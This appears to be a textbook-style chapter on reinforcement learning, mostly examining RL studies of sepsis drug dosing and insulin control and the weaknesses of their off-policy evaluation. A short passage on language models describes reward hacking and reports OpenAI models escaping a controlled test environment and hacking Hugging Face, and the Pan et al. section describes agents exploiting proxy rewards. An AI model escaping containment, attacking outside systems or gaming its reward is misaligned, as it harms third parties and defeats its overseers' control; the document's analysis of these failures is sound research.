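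Fixing the random seed can make training repeatable, but results still vary from one seed to another. *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on a robot simulator, produced five identical policies from five runs with the same seed on a hovering task. With five different seeds, the standard deviation of the final return was 7 per cent of its average. Identical reruns help in finding bugs, but they do not measure this variation.

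Training with more seeds reduces only some kinds of variation in results. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three sources of variation in a maze-like environment: the training seed, the maps in the test, and chance within the test episodes. More seeds reduce the first, more maps the second, and more test episodes the third. One common summary of whether an agent had acquired a skill mostly reflected noise from the test episodes.

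How much this matters depends on where training happens. A team that trains in a simulator can run twenty seeds and keep the best policy, so failed runs waste only computing time. But the team is choosing by simulated score, and the highest score may belong to the policy that gains most from the simulator's errors. A robot that learns online has only one run, and if that run is among the 30 per cent that fail, it fails on the real machine.

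### Language models

The same loop trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one) or a call to a tool such as a web search. The reward is a score from either a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Both are proxy rewards, and developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what they intended.

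Models with tools can also cause harm outside the training system. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the break-in and, separately, early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

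## Choosing drug doses for sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes a patient's organs fail. While treating the infection, intensive care doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either deprives the organs of blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body, and too much vasopressor increases the risk of bleeding and stroke. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient. Doctors adjust them many times over several days and learn only at the end whether the patient survives, which is the outcome that matters most. The problem therefore has the form of a Markov decision process. An agent can learn offline from hospital records of many thousands of such patients.

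The AI Clinician, a program published in 2018 by a team led from Imperial College London, learned doses from the hospital records of sepsis patients. The team reported that its policy had a higher value than the doctors' own. That claim depends on off-policy evaluation, which *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) examines, also using sepsis as its example.

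### From records to a policy

The developers took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They kept another 79,073 admissions, from 128 intensive care units elsewhere in the United States, for the final test. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into 4-hour steps, giving at most 18 decisions per patient.

The developers described a patient's condition at each step with 48 variables, including age, vital signs, blood tests and treatment so far. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became a state. Two more states stood for death and discharge. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels (none and four increasing ranges), so there were 25 possible actions. The reward was 0 until the end of the record, then 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100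 if not. The discount factor was 0.99.

The developers then counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. These counts gave them an estimate of the MDP's transition probabilities, so they didn't need a neural network. They found the optimal policy for this estimated MDP with policy iteration, a form of dynamic programming. Policy iteration starts from any policy, computes the value of every state under it, and then switches to the best action in each state. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

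The table is estimated from few records per entry. The 13,666 training admissions contain at most 246,000 steps, and 750 states with 25 actions make 18,750 combinations, so the average combination has at most about 13 records, spread over many possible next states. The developers sensibly left out transitions with fewer than five records, which confines the policy to doses that doctors gave fairly often. But five records are still few, and choosing the highest of up to 25 noisy estimates leads to overestimating the value of the chosen dose.

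Different clusterings produce different states and therefore different policies. The developers built 500 models, each from a different random 80 per cent of the Boston admissions, evaluated each on the remaining 20 per cent, and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. In the test hospitals, the chosen model's policy would have given less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. Patients would have received vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, rather than the actual 17 per cent.

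### Weighted importance sampling

Nobody treated these patients according to the policy, so the developers had to estimate its value from patients whose treatment happened to match it. In a simplified example, doctors choose once between a high and a low dose for each of 100 mild and 100 severe cases. They give the high dose to 10 of the mild cases and 50 of the severe ones.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
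|---|---|---|
| High dose | 9 of 10 survive | 25 of 50 survive |
| Low dose | 81 of 90 survive | 25 of 50 survive |

Importance sampling can estimate what the survival rate would be if everyone received the high dose. It weights each patient by the probability that this new policy would choose the dose the patient received, divided by the probability that the doctors would. A mild patient on the high dose has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, a severe patient on the high dose has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and patients on the low dose have a weight of 0. The weighted survival rate is (9 × 10 + 25 × 2)/(10 × 10 + 50 × 2) = 140/200, or 70 per cent, which is correct for this mix of patients. A plain average over the high-dose patients gives 34 survivors out of 60, or 57 per cent, which is too low because severe cases make up too large a share of them. Dividing by the sum of the weights is called weighted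 importance sampling, and its estimates have a small bias but vary much less than those obtained by dividing by the number of patients.

With a series of decisions, the weight is a product over all steps:

W = Π π(Aₜ | Sₜ) / b(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Here π is the new policy and b is the behaviour policy that produced the data, in this case the doctors'. The estimated value of π is ΣWG/ΣW, where G is a patient's return and the sums run over all patients.

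This product makes the method fragile. If π always recommends a single dose, every other dose has probability 0, so one disagreement anywhere in the record reduces the weight to 0. Suppose the doctors agree with the policy at 80 per cent of steps, independently at each step. Then 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8 per cent, of patients with full records match throughout, which is about 62 of the 3,417 admissions in the held-out fifth of the Boston data. At 25 per cent agreement, the expected number is practically zero, even among all 79,073 test admissions.

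The patients who do match can also have very unequal weights. If one of the 62 had a weight of 100 and the others had 1, the estimate would be about as uncertain as one from 2.6 equally weighted patients. The records also provide only an estimate of b. An error of 10 per cent in each ratio, always in the same direction, changes a weight by a factor of 5.6 over 18 steps.

The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which took the recommended dose 99 per cent of the time and some other dose 1 per cent of the time. Every patient then keeps some weight. But if that 1 per cent is spread evenly over the 24 other doses, each dose that differs from the recommendation leaves the patient with about 1/2,400 of the weight that a matching dose would have given, assuming the doctors were equally likely to choose either. The estimate therefore still depends on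 the few patients whose doses differed least often from the recommendations.

Agreement between actual and recommended doses in the test hospitals was modest. The actual vasopressor dose was very close to the recommended one 58 per cent of the time, and the fluid dose 36 per cent, so both were close at most 36 per cent of the time. Agreement was probably higher than these figures suggest, because two doses can differ by more than the developers' narrow margin and still count as the same action. Agreement also tends to persist within a patient, so more patients' treatment matches the recommendations at every step than if the steps were independent.

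### What a value of 84.5 means

On the test admissions, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors', on a scale from −100 to 100. The death rate and the discount account for the doctors' figure. The test data did not record survival at 90 days, so the developers used death in hospital, which was 16.4 per cent. Without discounting, the average return is 83.6 − 16.4 = 67.2. In a record of 18 steps, the discount multiplies the final reward by 0.99¹⁷, or 0.843, which lowers the average to about 57.

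By the same calculation, a policy that saved every patient would be worth 84.3, slightly less than the AI Clinician's estimated 84.5. Many stays were shorter than 72 hours, which raises the maximum, but whatever their lengths, a value of 84.5 implies that at least about 92 per cent of patients survive. Better doses of two treatments would then prevent at least about half of all deaths, which is hard to believe. More likely, the patients given most of the weight in the estimate happened to survive.

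The narrow range around the estimate doesn't rule this out. The developers drew 2,000 samples from the same patients and recalculated the value for each (a statistical bootstrap, unrelated to bootstrapping in TD learning), and half of the results lay between 84.3 and 87.7. If a few patients dominate the estimate and all of them lived, they also count as survivors in every resample that includes them.

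Choosing among 500 models also inflates the result on the Boston data. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the one with the highest estimate would on average appear three standard deviations better than it was. Testing on separate hospitals protects against this error, but not against a wrong estimate of the doctors' policy. When the developers kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and varied only that estimate, the policy met their own standard for a clear advantage, a lower confidence bound above the doctors' upper bound, in only 66.4 per cent of 500 attempts.

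### Confounding

Importance sampling corrects only for differences that the records show. In the example above, the dose makes no difference to survival, since 90 per cent of mild cases and 50 per cent of severe ones survive on either dose. If the records did not show severity, however, the survival rate would appear to be 57 per cent on the high dose and 76 per cent (106 out of 140) on the low dose. An agent that learned from these records would avoid the high dose, and off-policy evaluation on the same records would support its choice. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when something missing from the data, here severity, influences both the treatment and the outcome. A larger database would only make the same misleading percentages more precise.

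Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is. When doctors stop treating a patient who is dying, the record shows a low dose followed by death, and an agent may learn that more vasopressor would have saved the patient. The developers therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended and died within the next 24 hours. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the developers, conceded in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that some end-of-life patients with untreated low blood pressure will have remained in the data and distorted what the model learned. This error would favour more vasopressor, as the AI Clinician does, but nobody can tell from the records how much of the system's advice comes from the error.

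The developers also offered a simpler check than importance sampling. In the test hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones, and it rose with the gap in either direction. But this pattern may reflect how ill the patients were rather than how good the recommendations were. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given none 70 per cent of the time, so both must have chosen none at least 53 per cent of the time. Since the vasopressor doses agreed 58 per cent of the time, nearly all of the agreement was on giving no drug. Patients who need no vasopressor are less ill and less likely to die, while very ill patients receive large and changing doses, which leave more room for disagreement. Any policy that roughly identified the patients in shock might therefore produce a similar pattern.

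### Testing for plainly dangerous doses

Records are better suited to the narrower task of measuring how often a policy recommends doses that experts consider dangerous. Festor and colleagues defined four hazards and counted how often the doctors in the Boston data chose the dangerous treatment when the patient's condition made it possible. Two of the hazards involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

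| Hazard | How often doctors did this |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, but no fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, a large fluid surplus and high central venous pressure, but the maximum fluid dose | 37% |

Doctors made one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2 per cent. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079, about 6 per cent fewer. The difference was statistically significant for all four hazards except the third in the table. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous choice and retrained the policy with Q-learning. The new policy made 18,929 such choices, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

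The penalty discourages these choices without forbidding them. Death and survival are 200 points apart, so a 30-point penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. The agent will still recommend a hazardous dose if it estimates a larger gain than that, and confounding can easily produce such an estimate. A ban would be stricter, but it could also be wrong. As Festor and colleagues acknowledge, doctors sometimes have good reasons for these doses, such as deliberately keeping blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Low blood pressure also went untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, which suggests that doctors sometimes tolerated it on purpose.

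Retraining the policy to make it safer lowered its estimated value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. These estimates are weak evidence that the policy became safer without becoming less effective. If the scale is that of the 2018 study, 99.5 means that practically everyone survives and 0 means that about half of the patients die. In the Boston data of 2018, however, only 18.9 per cent died within 90 days.

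### Whether doctors would catch bad advice

The developers intended the AI Clinician to advise doctors, who would make the final decision, so its safety also depends on whether doctors notice bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive care doctors on a simulated ward. Each doctor examined six patients, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and prescribed doses. A screen then showed a recommended dose, and the doctor prescribed again and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose automatically.

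The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves rather than taking them from the AI Clinician. They made four safe and two unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on old records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 per cent if it includes cases where the doctor asked for the opinion of a senior colleague, who would probably have caught the error. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time, and senior doctors 28 per cent. In half of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, accepted advice they had first rejected.

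These rates would be less reassuring for a system that is usually right. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the experiment, they would let through 3 unsafe recommendations and stop about 280 safe ones, which would remove much of the system's benefit. Doctors might also become less watchful if they rarely saw an error. In the experiment, a third of the advice was unsafe, and the doctors had no time pressure and had settled on their own dose before they saw the system's recommendation.

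Doctors who stopped a recommendation were sometimes still influenced by it. After unsafe advice, vasopressor prescriptions shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors who changed their prescriptions most tended to be those who asked for help. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors and showed that they looked at the screen longer when the advice was unsafe. They did not spend longer on the explanations on the screen or look back more at the patient's monitor or chart. The experiment tested only gross errors. If a policy recommended slightly too much vasopressor for every patient, each recommendation would look reasonable, and a doctor at the bedside would have little chance of noticing the error.

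### When to start vasopressin

A newer study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addressed a narrower decision with more varied data. Patients in septic shock have such low blood pressure that they need a vasopressor, and doctors usually begin with norepinephrine. They may later add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established when. The study, known as OVISS, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for starting vasopressin. It covered 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. The rule came from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the main tests used 10,217 patients from the 227 other hospitals.

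The agent decided every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of the outside patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. In hours when the doctors' action matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule.

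The odds ratio does not measure the effect of using the rule, because no doctor saw the rule. Trials assign treatment at random so that the groups differ only by chance in everything else, including what nobody measured. In OVISS, doctors decided who received vasopressin and when, for reasons only partly recorded. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, the actual and recommended hours matched for only 14 per cent. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the measured differences but had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it.

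They calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, of 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both following the rule and survival by risk ratios of 1.46 each could account for the whole association. When deaths are common, a standard approximation converts the odds ratio to a risk ratio by taking its square root, here 0.9. The inverse is 1/0.9 = 1.11, so the E-value is 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. The same method applied to the upper confidence limit of 0.91 gives 1.27, and a hidden factor of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly be such a factor, because a team that acts quickly on one thing may act quickly on others.

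OVISS also included two falsification tests, which check for associations that shouldn't exist. One replaced death with an arbitrary outcome, whether death fell in an odd or an even time block, and the other replaced the rule with starting vasopressin in everyone after two hours. Neither found a significant association, but the 95 per cent intervals for the odds ratios were 0.94 to 1.44 and 0.94 to 1.30. The main result, an odds ratio of 0.81, is equivalent to 1.23 in the opposite direction (1/0.81). Both intervals include 1.23, so the tests could have missed a spurious effect of that size.

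The result also depended on choices made in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the steps were two hours long instead of one, when all parts of the reward had equal weight, and when the discount factor was 0.95 instead of 0.99. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and units, the odds ratio in the largest outside group was 0.87, with an interval that just included 1. A real benefit should still appear with two-hour steps, though these results don't show that the rule is wrong.

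In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors on reading such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem with the reward. Besides death, it included changes in blood pressure, blood tests, organ function and norepinephrine dose. A death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1, so repeated small gains could outweigh a death. Discounting makes this worse, because with hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a death at hour 120 subtracts only about 6 points when seen from the first hour, while an early reduction in norepinephrine counts almost in full. Since vasopressin is known to reduce the need for norepinephrine, this proxy reward favors starting vasopressin in nearly everyone, whether or not it saves lives.

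Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules used for comparison, such as starting vasopressin only once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. According to guidelines, some doctors start at 0.25 to 0.5, so OVISS compared its rule with unusually late treatment. A fairer comparison might have shown whether the agent had learned anything beyond "start earlier". Taken together, trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Better timing may still help, as some analyses of earlier trials suggest, but OVISS estimated a larger benefit than this evidence would lead one to expect.

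### The length of a step and the order of events

Doctors can change a dose at any moment, so the time steps in these studies are imposed by the analysis. Most sepsis studies copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours with otherwise identical methods. Steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall when the estimate of the doctors' policy stayed fixed, although the pattern changed with how the policies were trained. The comparison relied on off-policy evaluation, so it cannot show which policy would be best for patients.

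Long time steps can hide brief changes in a patient's condition. Within a four-hour step, blood pressure can collapse and recover, and the average may still look normal. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, uses 24-hour steps and acknowledges that they may miss rapid deterioration.

Shorter time steps make evaluation harder. A 72-hour record has 18 four-hour steps but 72 one-hour steps. Doctors would have to agree with a policy at nearly 95 per cent of the hourly steps for 1.8 per cent of patients to match it throughout, compared with 80 per cent of the four-hour steps. Shorter steps also make the same discount factor reduce later rewards more. At 0.99 per step, a reward 72 hours away keeps 83 per cent of its value with four-hour steps but only 48 per cent with hourly ones. An hourly model would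 need a discount factor of about 0.9975 to preserve the original balance between early and late rewards.

Averaging measurements within a time step can also obscure the order of events. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 50 for two hours, the doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 80 for the next two hours. The average for the four-hour step is 65. If the program pairs this average with the dose from the same step, the doctor appears to have started the drug at a pressure of 65, when the pressure was actually 50. Because the 65 already includes the drug's effect, the agent attributes part of the benefit to the patient's state instead of to the treatment. At the bedside, the agent could use only measurements from before the decision, so it would face a different problem from the one it learned.

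Sun and Tang cite earlier work on this kind of temporal misalignment in health records. It can be corrected by defining the state from measurements taken before the dose, for instance by pairing each step's dose with the previous step's averages. With four-hour steps, some of those measurements will be hours old when the agent uses them, which is another reason to use shorter steps. Shortening the steps does not correct the misalignment by itself, because an hourly average can still include the effects of a dose given in that hour.

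The AI Clinician's developers checked for a related error. The databases list a blood test under the time when staff took the sample, so the program had results that doctors had not yet seen. When the developers moved the recorded times of the slower tests four hours later, the estimated value barely changed, from 84.5 to 85.1. This small change is less reassuring because the estimate was already close to its maximum.

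### The lack of trials

The developers wrote in 2018 that the AI Clinician would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials. In 2022, Festor and colleagues still called the original version a proof of concept, not meant for use as it stood, and recommended more work on old records before any testing in hospitals. They then used a simulated ward to test how doctors reacted to written advice, but did not test the policy.

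Testing a policy only on old records is typical of the field. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a study of irregular records in simulated diabetes patients, includes a review of 50 offline studies in health care from 2016 to 2026. Three of them tested their policy prospectively on people, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on old records alone.

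Kalimouttou and colleagues also say that their rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it. It would be easier to test than the AI Clinician because it concerns one drug and one decision. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, far fewer than the 14,453 whose records OVISS used. Comparing the learned rule with an equally simple one, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches a fixed moderate dose, would also show whether it improves on simply starting vasopressin earlier.

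## Dosing insulin in simulators and in a small trial

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none of it and have to inject it or wear a pump. People with type 2 diabetes respond weakly to their own insulin, and many eventually need injections too. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, while too much can lower it so far within hours that the patient loses consciousness. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, so the effect of a dose is visible the same day, and an agent gets much faster feedback than it does in sepsis treatment. Agents can also practise on simulated patients.

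### Glucose control as a decision process

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a typical version of the task. Every five minutes, the agent receives a noisy glucose reading from a sensor and chooses how much insulin to give. A single reading does not fully describe the patient's state, because insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. If two patients both have a glucose level of 9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), one patient's level may be about to fall because of an earlier dose while the other's is about to rise after a meal. The agent therefore receives the last four hours of readings and doses.

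The delay also limits the choice of discount factor. If a dose causes low glucose two hours later, 24 five-minute steps lie between the action and the penalty. The penalty keeps 79 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only 8 per cent at γ = 0.9, where it would have little effect on what the agent learns.

The usual target range is 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. A simple reward for a glucose level G is 0 inside the range and negative outside it:

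r = −(G − 10) above the range, and r = −w × (3.9 − G) below it

The weight w expresses how much worse low glucose is than high glucose. Suppose a patient is at 15, and a small dose would bring the level down to 12. A large dose would bring it to 8 three times out of four, but to 2.9 the fourth time, when the patient eats less than planned. A reading of 12 earns −2 and a reading of 2.9 earns −w, so the small dose is worth −2 and the large dose −w/4. The large dose is therefore better if w = 1 (−0.25) but worse if w = 10 (−2.5). The preference changes at w = 8, and the designer can't determine from the data whether w should be above or below 8.

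Published rewards are smoother but involve the same judgement. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* uses a medical risk index,

g(x) = 15.09 × (ln(x)^1.084 − 5.381)²

where x is glucose in milligrams per decilitre (18 times the value in mmol/L). The reward is 5.1 − g(x), multiplied by 10 when it is positive. A level of 3.0 mmol/L, which is 0.9 below the range, costs as much as 12.9, which is 2.9 above it, so the index does penalise lows more heavily. The multiplication by 10 has a less obvious effect. Ten minutes at the ideal level of about 6.2 earn 51 points, ten minutes at the edge of the range earn about 0, and ten minutes at 2.0, a medical emergency, cost 24. Drifting from the ideal to the edge therefore loses the agent twice as many points as falling from the edge to 2.0. A separate penalty of 10,000 applies only below 0.6 or above 33.3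 mmol/L.

### The UVA/Padova simulator

The standard simulator for training such agents models type 1 diabetes and was developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. It has 300 virtual patients, and a widely used open version has 30, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. The patients differ in properties such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. Training one policy on many of these patients is a form of domain randomisation.

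The FDA, the American drug regulator, accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal tests before a human trial, but not for the trial itself. The standard equations describe the effects of meals and insulin on glucose, but not the effects of exercise, infection or stress, which can all change how much insulin a person needs. An agent in the simulator may also receive the exact carbohydrate content of every meal, which real patients have to estimate. A policy could therefore work well for all 300 virtual patients and still give too much insulin to someone who has just been for a run.

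### Proxy rewards and larger networks

Even in a perfect simulator, an agent can learn the wrong thing from a proxy reward. Pan and colleagues studied this in simulations of glucose control, road traffic and epidemic restrictions, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them and then scored the agents on the true aim. They also varied how capable the agents were, mainly by making the neural networks larger.

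In the glucose task, the proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerous glucose levels. The true aim was to minimise the expected cost of treatment, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit caused by low glucose. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

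Most doctors would probably prefer the proxy to the cost measure. Pan and colleagues justify the cost measure by correctly pointing out that some patients cannot afford the safest treatment, but it counts none of the harm of an episode beyond the hospital bill. The result shows that two reasonable aims can diverge as agents improve, but it is not an example of an agent damaging a patient's health to raise its score.

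The traffic task is a clearer failure. The aim was to shorten the average journey time, and the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway by slowing the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road permanently. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway kept moving fast, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

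For five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell sharply at a particular size, when the agent switched to a different strategy, and in the fifth, the glucose task, it fell gradually. Sudden changes are harder to anticipate because they don't show up in tests on smaller networks. More training could have the same effect as a larger network. In Riverraid, one proxy and the true score rose together at first, but then the true score fell while the proxy kept rising.

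In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the difference between them. Checking that a proxy tracks the real aim in past data is therefore not enough to rule out exploitation. Training searches for unusual situations with a high proxy reward, and the past data may not include them.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without knowing the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. They tested this only on the traffic and epidemic tasks. Each detector they report in detail had at least one task on which it rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50.

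### Forcing irregular decisions onto a schedule

Another problem for agents that learn from hospital records is that staff measure glucose and change doses at irregular times. Designers usually resample the data into equal time windows, as in the sepsis studies, and average what happened in each. Of 50 offline studies in health care, 43 did this. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) used the diabetes simulator to test how the resulting policies perform in live use in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*. They expanded the work in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*.

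The researchers modified the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. An agent trained with PPO stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor and produced 10 million steps of records from 18 virtual patients. The researchers then made several versions of these records. One kept the true intervals. Another, the interpolated version, treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, even when the dose had not changed. Two more averaged the data over windows of two and four hours. The researchers trained three offline algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and tested the policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

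With the true intervals, the two algorithms that learn from rewards clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With four-hour windows, the length most sepsis studies use, every algorithm did worse than the doctor, and scores were up to 60 per cent lower than with the unaltered records. On averaged data, nearly all runs of the third algorithm, which only imitates the recorded doses, ended early at an extreme glucose level.

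Frost and colleagues propose three mechanisms. The first is that averaging creates histories that never happened. Averaging can hide brief extremes, as it can in sepsis records, and it can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures a glucose level of 15 at 9.00 and raises the insulin at 9.14. If the windows run from 4.00 to 8.00 and from 8.00 to 12.00, the program pairs the dose with the average of the earlier window, perhaps 8, to avoid the time-index error described for sepsis. It then counts the reading of 15 as part of what followed the dose, so an agent would learn that giving more insulin at a normal level makes glucose rise.

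This reversal is common in real records. In 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, the median time between a high reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77 per cent of the time, and in the same four-hour window about 94 per cent. Resampling the records reversed more than 70 per cent of such pairs.

The second mechanism is the delay before the agent can adjust the infusion rate. A policy trained to make decisions every ten minutes may choose a high rate because, in training, it could lower the rate at the next step. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient receives twelve times as much insulin at that rate as they would have in ten minutes.

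The third mechanism is the accumulation of errors. If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of taking the patient into a condition the records don't cover, making twelve ten-minute decisions instead of one two-hour decision raises the risk to about 11 per cent. Frost and colleagues suggest this mechanism because policies trained on the interpolated records still did poorly when they could act every ten minutes, the same interval as in training. The second mechanism cannot explain that result. No experiment measured each mechanism's contribution separately.

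Retrospective evaluation did not reveal the harm because it relied on the same altered records used to train the policies. In the same way, the delivery robot's choice of the slippery route would have passed a test in the faulty workshop simulator. The researchers used fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation that trains a network to predict a policy's return from recorded steps. For policies trained on averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the simulated doctor's, but in live use those policies only matched the doctor or did worse. The predictions were fairly accurate on the unaltered records and on the interpolated ones, where every reading was genuine. This suggests that averaging was the main cause of the inflated predictions.

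The remedy is to keep the true intervals and discount by elapsed time, multiplying the next value by γᵏ instead of γ after a decision that lasts k steps. This is called a semi-Markov decision process. It worked well here, but the random intervals did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Records with many more measurements per patient might also lose less through averaging. The size of the effect in a hospital is therefore unknown.

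### A policy learned from hospital records

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on hospital records and then tested it in patients. Their system, RL-DITR, learned from 119,941 days of treatment of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes who had received insulin in two Shanghai hospitals. They divided each day into seven periods, around meals and at bedtime. These fixed periods follow the ward's routine, so they probably distort the order of events less than arbitrary four-hour windows would.

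A neural network first learned to predict a patient's next condition and glucose level from the history and the insulin dose. This patient model then served as a simulator for training the policy. The policy learned by a policy gradient method from both recorded and simulated treatment, with an added penalty for departing from the dose the doctor had given. The penalty keeps the policy close to doses for which the patient model has data. To recommend the next day's insulin, the system simulates seven steps ahead and chooses the sequence with the highest predicted return.

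The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in one test set and 2.3 in another. The target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide, so a patient with a predicted level of 5 could easily be below 3.9. Any reading below 3.9 gets the minimum reward of −1, so a severe low is penalised no more than a mild one. Wang and colleagues defended the patient model as a training environment partly because its estimated rewards correlated with the time patients spent in range (0.80 and 0.73). The traffic and epidemic experiments show why a correlation in recorded data is weak support for a reward that a policy will then maximise.

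Much of the early testing measured agreement with doctors. The system's doses differed from those in the records by 1.1 units on average, but a policy that copied the doctors exactly would have scored a perfect 0 without improving treatment. A comparison with an expert panel was more informative. On 226 doses for 40 patients, the system differed from the panel's recommendation by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. In a blinded comparison at another hospital, experts preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65 per cent of cases. These results suggest that the system could help less experienced doctors, provided that the doses experts prefer lead to better glucose control.

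### The trial of 16 patients

In the trial, held in one Shanghai hospital in 2022, 16 patients with type 2 diabetes received doses from the system for up to five days. Doctors checked every recommendation and accepted 90 per cent. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61 to 86 per cent. Time below the range hardly changed, at 1.2 and 1.3 per cent. No patient had a severe low, but with only 16 patients this is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in six.

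The trial could not show whether the system was better or worse than a doctor, because every patient received its recommendations and there was no control group. Glucose would probably have fallen without the system, since the patients had entered hospital because their diabetes was badly controlled, and they ate standard meals while someone adjusted their insulin daily. Wang and colleagues had calculated how many patients they needed by assuming a fall of 2.5 mmol/L, a figure they took from earlier patients whose doctors had adjusted the insulin. Glucose fell by the same amount in the trial, so the system may have done exactly as well as ordinary care. The researchers aimed only to assess whether the system was feasible and safe, and their main measure was the change in average daily glucose.

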